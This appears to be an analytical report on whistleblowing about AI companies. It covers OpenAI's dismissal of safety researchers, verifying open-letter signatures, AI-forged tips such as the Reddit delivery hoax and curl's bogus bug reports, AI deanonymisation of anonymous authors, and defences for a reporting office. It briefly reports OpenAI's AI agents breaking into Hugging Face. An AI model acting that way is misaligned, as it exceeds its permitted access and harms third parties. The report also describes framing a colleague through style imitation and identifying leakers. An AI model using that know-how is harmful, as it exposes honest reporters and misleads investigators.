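Turner described trying to stop Google from signing a deal with the Pentagon that he thought lacked restrictions on weapons and surveillance. He had sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, whom Turner named. Turner said that they never finished evaluating the proposal and that Google signed in the meantime. He could hardly have told this story anonymously, because Google knew who had sent the 25 pages. Giving his name therefore sacrificed little protection, and it let him include details that Hassabis and both executives could confirm or dispute.

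A name is less informative when the person left the company before the events they describe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified under subpoena, criticised OpenAI for taking days to discover that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. He had left OpenAI by 2024, when he signed *A Right to Warn*. His experience there may help him interpret the incident, but he did not witness it as an employee.

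OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear at the New York City Council hearing after the speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The hearing did little to test the witnesses' claims. When the speaker asked the companies to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, replied "I don't know" and said that even a 1 per cent chance would be unacceptable. The council was also considering a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of fines, much as the SEC does.

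Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, reported that within days of Coxon's resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Coxon's posts probably added to the pressure on them, but the attack on Hugging Face and a large staff letter in July had already drawn attention to the issue, so the timing alone can't show how much difference he made.

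### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, in a dispute that became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

The table lists the reasons the three say OpenAI gave them, based on Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The last column lists records that could help an investigator.

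| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | His messages to METR and the instructions he had received |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with an implication that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets | The material he sent to outsiders |
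| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she later asked the IT department to remove it | The access log and her request to the IT department |

OpenAI gave a different account, telling NPR that all three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. The company has not published details of any violation.

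Both accounts may be partly true. An employee can break a rule about handling information while doing sincere safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. An investigator would therefore need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules.

Speaking publicly let the researchers answer specific accusations. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their work and denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Readers can be confident about the researchers' positions at OpenAI, but the company holds most of the evidence about why it dismissed them. METR should have copies of the messages Korbak sent it, but it declined to comment to NPR.

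OpenAI dismissed the three before they published their letter, so the case does not show what happens to people who make a public disclosure under their own names. If their account is right, they got into trouble for working with outside experts, whom in Korbak's case OpenAI itself had invited. If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals were ordinary discipline. The three feared that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Uncertainty could have that effect even if OpenAI had good reasons, because nobody outside the investigation can tell which conduct led to the dismissals.

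### Checking signatures on open letters

*A Right to Warn* had 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter opened on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures from staff at leading AI companies, and the total later reached 1,171. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394, about a third of the total.

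Signature counts are only useful if someone checks the signatures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute did not verify signatures at first, and the list included false ones for Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* seem to have been more careful. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes the 1,134 signatories as verified employees but does not explain how they were verified. The signatories shown most prominently appear under their own names, usually with job titles, and include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Such people would soon object to a forged signature, but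 an invented junior engineer would be harder to notice, so the organisers' checks matter most for the names that few readers recognise.

A simple way to check that a letter's signatories work at the company is to send a confirmation link to each person's work email address, but this would leave a record on the employer's mail server. That record poses little risk to signatories when the chief executive has signed the same letter, but a serious risk when the letter criticises the company. To prevent one person from signing anonymously many times, the organisers could check each person's employment and then withhold the name, or accept a cryptographic proof of employment.

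Organisers should also say whom they are counting. AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, from a group of Amazon employees campaigning on climate change, demands a more responsible approach to AI and lists more than 1,000 employees separately from more than 4,000 outside supporters. A single total of more than 5,000 would have made support among staff look about five times as large.

A genuine signature is stronger evidence of sincerity when the signer risks something by signing. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. Their employees therefore had little to fear from signing, and some may have wanted to please their managers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against centralised regulation on the day of the launch, according to Huxiu, but Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed. Zhao is less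 likely to have signed to please the boss.

The letter shows that many well-placed people wanted governments to be able to slow AI development. It did not call for an immediate slowdown or allege wrongdoing by any company. More signatures would make the letter better evidence of staff opinion, but they could not confirm an event such as a stopped safety test.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work within a company can check facts that journalists and people who sign open letters usually can't prove to the public. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records. Their report, which METR released in late August 2026, described the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved, so readers did not have to rely on an unnamed employee or OpenAI's own account. Sam Altman,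 OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access.

Suppose the employee who saw a manager stop a safety test told an evaluator of this kind. The evaluator could check the log to confirm that the test ended on the fourth day and find out whether another team had finished it. An evaluator with the right expertise could also judge whether four days had been enough. The employee would not have to take documents out of the company, and the public would not need to know about the complaint.

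But if the evaluator asked for logs only after complaints, the company would learn from the request that somebody had complained, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. The safest arrangement is to send the evaluator the logs for every release automatically. The company then learns nothing from the evaluator's access, though pointed questions about the fourth day could still raise suspicion.

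Evaluators also have limited time and depend on the company's cooperation. METR and Redwood's researchers called their investigation "brief". Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what outside evaluators could see, though OpenAI said it remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators. An evaluator that can lose its access at any time may hesitate to publish harsh criticism. A contract guaranteeing access for a fixed period would reduce that pressure.

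Access to records is not enough if important decisions go unrecorded. A manager might end a test by spoken instruction, and the log might show only that the software stopped. The evaluator would then have to interview the testers, and preferably all eight of them, so that the company could not tell who had raised the matter.

The testers would also need to know what they were allowed to say. A written agreement could let any employee answer an evaluator's questions about safety, list the few subjects that require permission, and name someone who can settle doubtful cases quickly. Employees could then check the rules before speaking to an evaluator, though the agreement could not protect someone who leaked unrelated secrets.

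## How generative AI makes false reports cheaper and anonymity weaker

Generative AI can produce a convincing false report with supporting documents in minutes, which makes anonymous reports harder to believe. It can also help a company work out who wrote a true report, which makes it harder for reporters to stay anonymous.

Recipients of reports have long treated effort as a sign of sincerity, because few people would spend a week forging a technical document for fun. The weight a feature of a report deserves depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the feature is in true reports than in false ones.

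The table uses invented figures to show what happens when liars can produce most features almost for free.

| Feature | True reports with it | False reports with it, before AI | False reports with it, with AI | Ratio before | Ratio with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed internal document | 30% | 1% | 20% | 30 | 1.5 |
| Picture of a staff badge | 20% | 2% | 20% | 10 | 1 |
| Fluent technical language | 80% | 20% | 80% | 4 | 1 |
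| Non-public detail that the office confirms in company records | 25% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50 | 50 |

If one report in 50 is true, an internal document used to raise a report's chance of being true from 2 to 38 per cent. Now that AI can fake such documents, one raises the chance to only 3 per cent. A detail confirmed against the company's records keeps its value because neither an outsider nor the outsider's AI model has access to those records.

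Polished writing isn't a sign of lying, since honest people also use AI to write. It has simply stopped being useful evidence.

### A hoax with a badge and an 18-page document

In early January 2026 a Reddit user called Trowaway_whistleblow claimed to be a software engineer at a food delivery company. The post alleged that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and hid better-paid orders from those who seemed most desperate. It received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot on X had more than 36 million views.

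In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, technology journalist Casey Newton describes contacting the Reddit user and asking for proof of identity. The user sent a picture of an Uber Eats staff badge and, the next morning, an 18-page paper, marked confidential, with charts and formulas describing the scoring system. Newton admits that the paper fooled him at first. He writes that for most of his career it would have seemed credible, largely because of the time needed to make it.

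Several checks exposed the hoax:

- Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could explain the paper, and the user offered nobody.
- Google's Gemini found a hidden watermark in the badge, which showed that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of it.
- Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile. The user said goodbye and later deleted the account they had used to contact him.
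- A former engineer at a ride-sharing company found mistakes in the paper and explained that such companies write narrow reports on experiments and don't set out sinister plans in writing.

The paper also supported every allegation in the post, even those unrelated to the score, which real documents rarely do.

Some of these checks would work better than others against a more careful forger. The watermark exposed the badge only because the forger had used a Google tool and left the mark intact. Refusing to give a name is weak evidence of forgery, because frightened employees refuse too. Suppose 90 per cent of forgers and 40 per cent of honest sources break off contact when a journalist asks for their name. The likelihood ratio is then 0.44, so breaking off should lower the journalist's confidence in the source but is far from proof of a lie. The former engineer's advice is harder to get around,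 because a forger would need to know how the company really works.

DoorDash and Uber Eats both denied the claims. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* reported that The Verge, another news site, had also received a badge that appeared to be AI-generated. According to *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026), some news outlets lent the allegations credibility before journalists exposed the evidence as fake. Even reporters who published nothing lost time they could have spent on real sources.

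### The flood at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of devices and applications. Its maintainers used to pay outsiders who found security flaws, an arrangement called a *bug bounty*. During 2025 they received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, analyzed an AI-generated vulnerability report in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report named a function that was not in curl and described a crash that never happened. It included made-up output from a debugger, a tool programmers use to examine a running program. Stenberg had asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people soon stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open new accounts, a weakness that Wang and colleagues also describe in online communities.

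The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026. What followed was unexpected.

| Period | Reports | Quality | What the project did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to January 2026 | More than double the rate of earlier years | Many invented flaws | Ended the bounty |
| March to April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% confirmed as security flaws, at least as high as before AI | Returned to HackerOne, a reporting platform it had left in February |
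| July 2026 | None accepted | | Closed its inbox for about five weeks |
| October 2026 | About 10 a day in the busiest week | Typically accurate, but often about minor flaws | Required reports of less serious flaws to be public |

The spring figures come from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the summer closure from Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), and the October rate from Stenberg's weekly update *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026). Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared by October, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

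Ending the bounty removed a reason to send junk reports, but AI models were also improving, so the case can't show which change mattered more. The total number of reports didn't stay down after the bounty ended.

Accurate reports turned out to be harder to handle than false ones. Stenberg said in his talk that assessing a report takes between hours and days, and that higher-quality reports take longer. Even at two hours each, ten reports a day would take 20 hours of work. In May, Stenberg described an "avalanche" and pressure he had never experienced before (quoted in Willison, *26th May 2026*, 2026).

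Encouragingly, in the curl case AI now often supplies a *reproducer*, a short program that triggers the flaw, so the maintainers can check whether the flaw exists. Someone who reports that a public chatbot gives dangerous instructions could likewise include the exact questions that produce them. But no reproducer can show that a meeting took place or that a safety test was stopped. Better models would help a liar describe such a test more convincingly without giving the recipient any new way to check the claim.

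### Twenty thousand comments on a clean-air rule

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality regulator voted on a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 public comments opposed it, while most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

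A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for "grassroots advocacy". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. Canary Media describes the consultant behind it as having industry ties.

The regulator's staff noticed suspicious patterns in the language and technical data of the emails. They contacted about 175 of the supposed senders to ask whether they had written them. Five replied, and three said they had not, Planning Magazine reported. State lawmakers asked for an investigation in March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

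Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were false. Even if those who replied were typical, the share of named senders who had not sent a comment could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. The regulator also did not establish that AI had written the comments, but for a public body that matters less than whether the named people agreed to send them. An honest objection that a resident asks AI to draft still expresses a real opinion, whereas a letter sent in a stranger's name does not, even if it is handwritten.

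An office that receives AI safety reports could make the same mistake as a board that counts comments if it treated 500 letters about one company as 500 witnesses. A single campaign could then look like a crisis. The office would do better to check what information each letter adds to the others, and to use a reply channel to confirm with a sample of the writers that they sent the letters.

### Who might send false reports about AI companies

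AIWI's collection, described earlier, presents none of its anonymous disclosures as a hoax or an AI-generated fake. This is only mildly reassuring, because a fake that journalists caught would be missing from the collection, and an undetected one would look like a true story.

The cases from other fields give some idea of who might try.

| Sender | Possible aim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prankster | Attention or amusement | A researcher's guess about the Reddit hoax, whose author and motive remain unknown |
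| Bounty hunter | Payment | Invented flaws sent to curl while it paid for real ones |
| Campaigner or lobbyist | Making support look broader | The clean-air comments, although nobody knows how many were false |
| Rival company | Delaying a competitor's release | Conjecture |
| Investor | Profiting from a fall in the share price | Conjecture |
| Accused company | Burying true reports or discrediting the channel | Conjecture, though state influence operations have used similar tactics |
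| AI agent | Completing a task someone gave it | An automated report of 45 flaws to curl |

Rivals and short sellers had a motive to make accusations before AI, and AI makes it easier to act on that motive. But having a motive is not evidence that any of them have acted on it.

A company could bury true reports under false ones, and the usual defences would fail. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Casey Newton of Platformer that Russian influence operations use false leads to keep journalists busy. Newton also recalls a 2017 leak about the French presidential candidate Emmanuel Macron, which mixed real emails with forged ones to make the forgeries more believable. A company could do the same to an office that receives reports, with little risk of failing a test of whether the sender is an insider, because it knows the right answers. It could also send a few elaborate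 fakes, wait for the office to act on them and then publicly expose them.

Such a plan would be dangerous for the company because several people would have to know about it, and any of them could report it. The office could also limit the damage by never acting publicly on a report until it had evidence from another source.

### When the reporter is an AI agent

On 5 November 2026, the curl project received an automated email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important free software for security flaws. The email listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the service rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the rest as low. It supplied a separate write-up and a reproducer for each, and in many cases a suggested fix.

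The maintainers had asked for the scan and knew which company was responsible for it. An office could similarly require reports from AI agents to name an operator and include evidence that staff can test, and it could limit the number of reports. This would not expose employees who are afraid to be named, because the operator of a scanning service normally has no need to hide.

An AI agent inside a company could, in principle, also report that a manager had stopped a test. It might have access to the logs and no career to lose. But a person could instruct the agent to make an accusation or give it a misleading selection of files. The office receiving the report would have to ask who set the agent's task and what it could see, because it could not judge sincerity from the agent's confident tone.

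Agents also make it harder to tell whether reports are independent. Stenberg noticed that curl was receiving very detailed duplicate reports because several people were running the same tools. Employees who ask the same model to interpret a test log may all repeat its mistake. Asking reporters which parts they saw themselves and which an AI system inferred would help staff count the evidence correctly.

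### Naming an author from one piece of writing

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gives anonymous authors the clearest warning. The researchers gave AI models a single text and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, no list of suspects and no other samples of the author's writing, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

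The researchers used some texts whose authors had never been publicly identified, including 15,136 peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Other texts had appeared online too recently to be in the models' training data. The table gives results for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Text | Author named correctly |
|---|---|
| Confidential ICML 2020 reviews | 55% |
| Signed reviews for journals in the *Nature* family | 78% |
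| Recent Reddit comments, all users tested | 31% |
| Comments by users with over 500 posts in that forum in the past year | 69% |
| Comments by users with no posts there in the past year | 2% |
| Stories by authors with no profile on Goodreads, a book review site | 4% |

People who have published more are much easier to identify. The researchers asked Fable 5.2 to rate how familiar each ICML reviewer's name was. It then correctly attributed 76 per cent of the reviews by people it had rated most familiar and none by people it had rated unknown. Longer texts were generally easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 also identified the reviewer in 80 per cent of reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17 per cent of the others.

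AI models have quickly become better at identifying anonymous writers. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, could name her from unpublished drafts (*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, The Argument). Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that 150 words were enough, but that the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names.

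AI researchers often write papers, reviews and posts, so many of them resemble the people in these tests who were easiest to identify. Among the eight people who knew about the stopped safety test, a well-known scientist would be easier to identify than a junior engineer with no public writing. The company might still identify the engineer, because it has years of internal messages from all eight. Comparing a letter with those messages should be easier than picking its author out of everyone in the world, though Desai and colleagues did not test this.

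A company could also discard many of a model's mistakes by ignoring low-confidence answers and any name outside the eight testers. When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25 per cent on the public texts, it was right 87 per cent of the time. If that holds for letters like the employee's, and one in ten of the 13 per cent of wrong answers names another tester, then an answer that names a tester with at least that confidence has a 87 / (87 + 1.3), or about 98.5 per cent, chance of being right.

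That figure applies only if nobody is trying to mislead the company. Desai and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users from their usernames alone. For 45 per cent of the 166 users whom the model both knew well and could identify from their real comments, the same model attributed at least one of two imitations to the user being imitated. A malicious employee might therefore write a false report in a colleague's style, and a company that trusted the software's attribution would punish the colleague.

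### Searching for clues in what the author knows

The facts an author reveals can also identify them, whatever their writing style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave AI agents summaries of what people had revealed about themselves online, with names and direct links removed. The agents, which could search the web, correctly identified 226 of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

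These users had all linked their forum accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden. The researchers also tested the agents on 33 scientists whose partly redacted interviews Anthropic had published. They judged that the agents had identified nine, but could not confirm every match.

OpenAI reportedly has a tool that uses the same kind of clue with much better data. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a February 2026 story in The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. When a news article reveals internal information, the security team gives the article to a version of ChatGPT that can search company documents, Slack messages and email. The tool finds files or conversations containing the same information and shows who had access to them. It is not clear whether OpenAI has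 caught anyone this way.

Someone who had access to a document did not necessarily leak it. If 40 employees could open a document and one of them described it to a colleague who then leaked it, the tool could point to 40 innocent people and miss the colleague. The list would still give investigators a starting point. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for transparency about the tool, and legal scholars questioned whether using it complied with California labour law, according to AIWI.

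The same method could expose an employee who had written only to a government office. If the office quoted the letter when it questioned the company, the company could search its messages for the quoted facts. The office should put its questions in its own words and ask for a wider set of records than it needs.

### What rewriting can hide

The obvious defence is to have AI rewrite the letter. Desai and colleagues used one model to disguise the style of texts while keeping their meaning, then had two models try to identify the authors again. The success rate fell from about 41 to 15 per cent for peer reviews supplied by the researchers and some colleagues. Rewriting helped well-known authors less: for 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model named the author in 32 cases before rewriting and about 27 afterwards.

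Rewriting a text's style does not remove the identifying facts in it. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested ways of removing such facts from 53 interviews whose participants AI agents could already identify. Standard software that deletes names, dates and similar details left between 26 and 40 participants identifiable, depending on which model did the searching. The paper's own method, which finds any details that might help a search and makes them vaguer, left between 0 and 7 identifiable and preserved about three-quarters of the information that a researcher might want to analyse.

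The missing quarter could be what an investigator needs, such as the day the test stopped. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) similarly found that mathematical methods of protecting text reduced the risk but also made the text much less useful.

Where the employee does the rewriting also matters, because an OpenAI employee who pasted the letter into ChatGPT would be sending it to their employer's servers. Li and colleagues found that models small enough to run on a private computer protected people about as well as a commercial one.

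### How defences against floods can hurt honest reporters

An office that wants to reject all AI-written reports now has accurate tools for doing so. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. But such a filter would also reject letters from employees who had used AI to hide their style. If six of ten honest reporters had done this, the office would lose most of its true reports, and the next employees would learn that they had to write in their own recognisable words.

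Models can also judge whether a text's *ideas* came from a person or from AI, even if AI wrote the words. That seems fairer to people who disguise their writing, but it doesn't identify lies, because a malicious colleague who invents a story and asks AI to write it up has still supplied the ideas.

**AI triage** would be more useful. Software would read every report and decide which ones staff should see first. The detection test cost $27 per 1,000 documents with one of the models, so at a similar price an office could sort 12,000 reports for about $320. The software could also group duplicates and pick out claims that staff can check. It would be less reliable at judging importance. Stenberg finds that AI is still poor at telling a security flaw from an ordinary bug, or a serious flaw from a minor one.

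Staff would need to read some of the rejected reports to learn what the software was missing. If one rejected report in 100 is important and staff read five a month, they will find an important one about every 20 months, on average. The software could also weaken anonymity, because a model that reads a report may be able to identify its author. The office should run the software on computers it controls and forbid staff from asking who wrote a report.

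Requiring deposits would make it expensive to send many false reports. Suppose each reporter pays $100 per report and loses it if staff judge the report abusive. If staff catch 95 per cent of forged reports and wrongly penalise 10 per cent of honest ones, the average cost is $95 per forged report and $10 per honest one. A prankster would probably not spend $95,000 to send 1,000 forged reports, but an AI company trying to hide a real warning among them could easily afford it.

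Losing anonymity is a more serious problem for honest employees than losing $10 on average. A bank transfer or card payment would reveal their names to somebody, and a lawyer who paid for them would still need to get the money from them. Many concern reports never receive a clear verdict, so reporters would have to trust staff not to treat unproven reports as abusive. Low-paid contractors might not report even if they were certain of a refund.

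**Proof of personhood** would show that each account belongs to a different person, for example by checking an identity document or scanning a face. The air quality regulator is considering requiring human verification. This could make it harder for one campaign to pose as thousands of residents, but it wouldn't show that a person works at an AI company or is telling the truth. It might also leave a record of who prepared to send a report. Rate-limiting tags on anonymous staff credentials can limit repeated reports without such a record, if every employee receives a credential.

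curl's latest remedy would be the most dangerous one to copy. Since 26 October 2026, the project has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that volunteers can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains that over 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below high severity, and accepts that publishing them gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. That may be a sensible bargain for software bugs, whose finders often want credit. If an AI safety office published every concern it considered minor, companies could search the text for clues to its author, and employees would have to guess in advance whether the office would consider their concern serious enough to keep private.

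Closing the inbox for a month would also be worse for an AI safety office than for a software project. A minor software flaw can often wait a month, but an office that closed its inbox for July might not read a warning about a July release until after the release.

### Questions that a forger can't easily answer

Asking for checkable details burdens honest reporters less than these measures do, provided the office asks for the right ones. A name or a copy of a badge exposes an honest employee, and requiring the badge no longer stops forgers. Asking about the company's work can be safer for the employee and more informative.

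Suppose the office asks the employee which internal team was due to receive the test results, and there are 50 plausible answers. If a real tester would answer correctly 90 per cent of the time and a forger 2 per cent of the time by guessing, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 45. The office has to be able to confirm the answer without revealing why it is asking, perhaps from records it collects for every release.

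Even if only eight people know the answer, sharing it with the office does little harm unless staff repeat it to the company. They could reduce that risk by storing answers separately from the report and leaving them out of any letter to the company.

A model may be able to work out more than the office expects from job advertisements, conference talks and published papers. Before using a question, staff could word it so that it reveals nothing about the report and put it to a capable model with web access, to check whether a forger could find the answer the same way.
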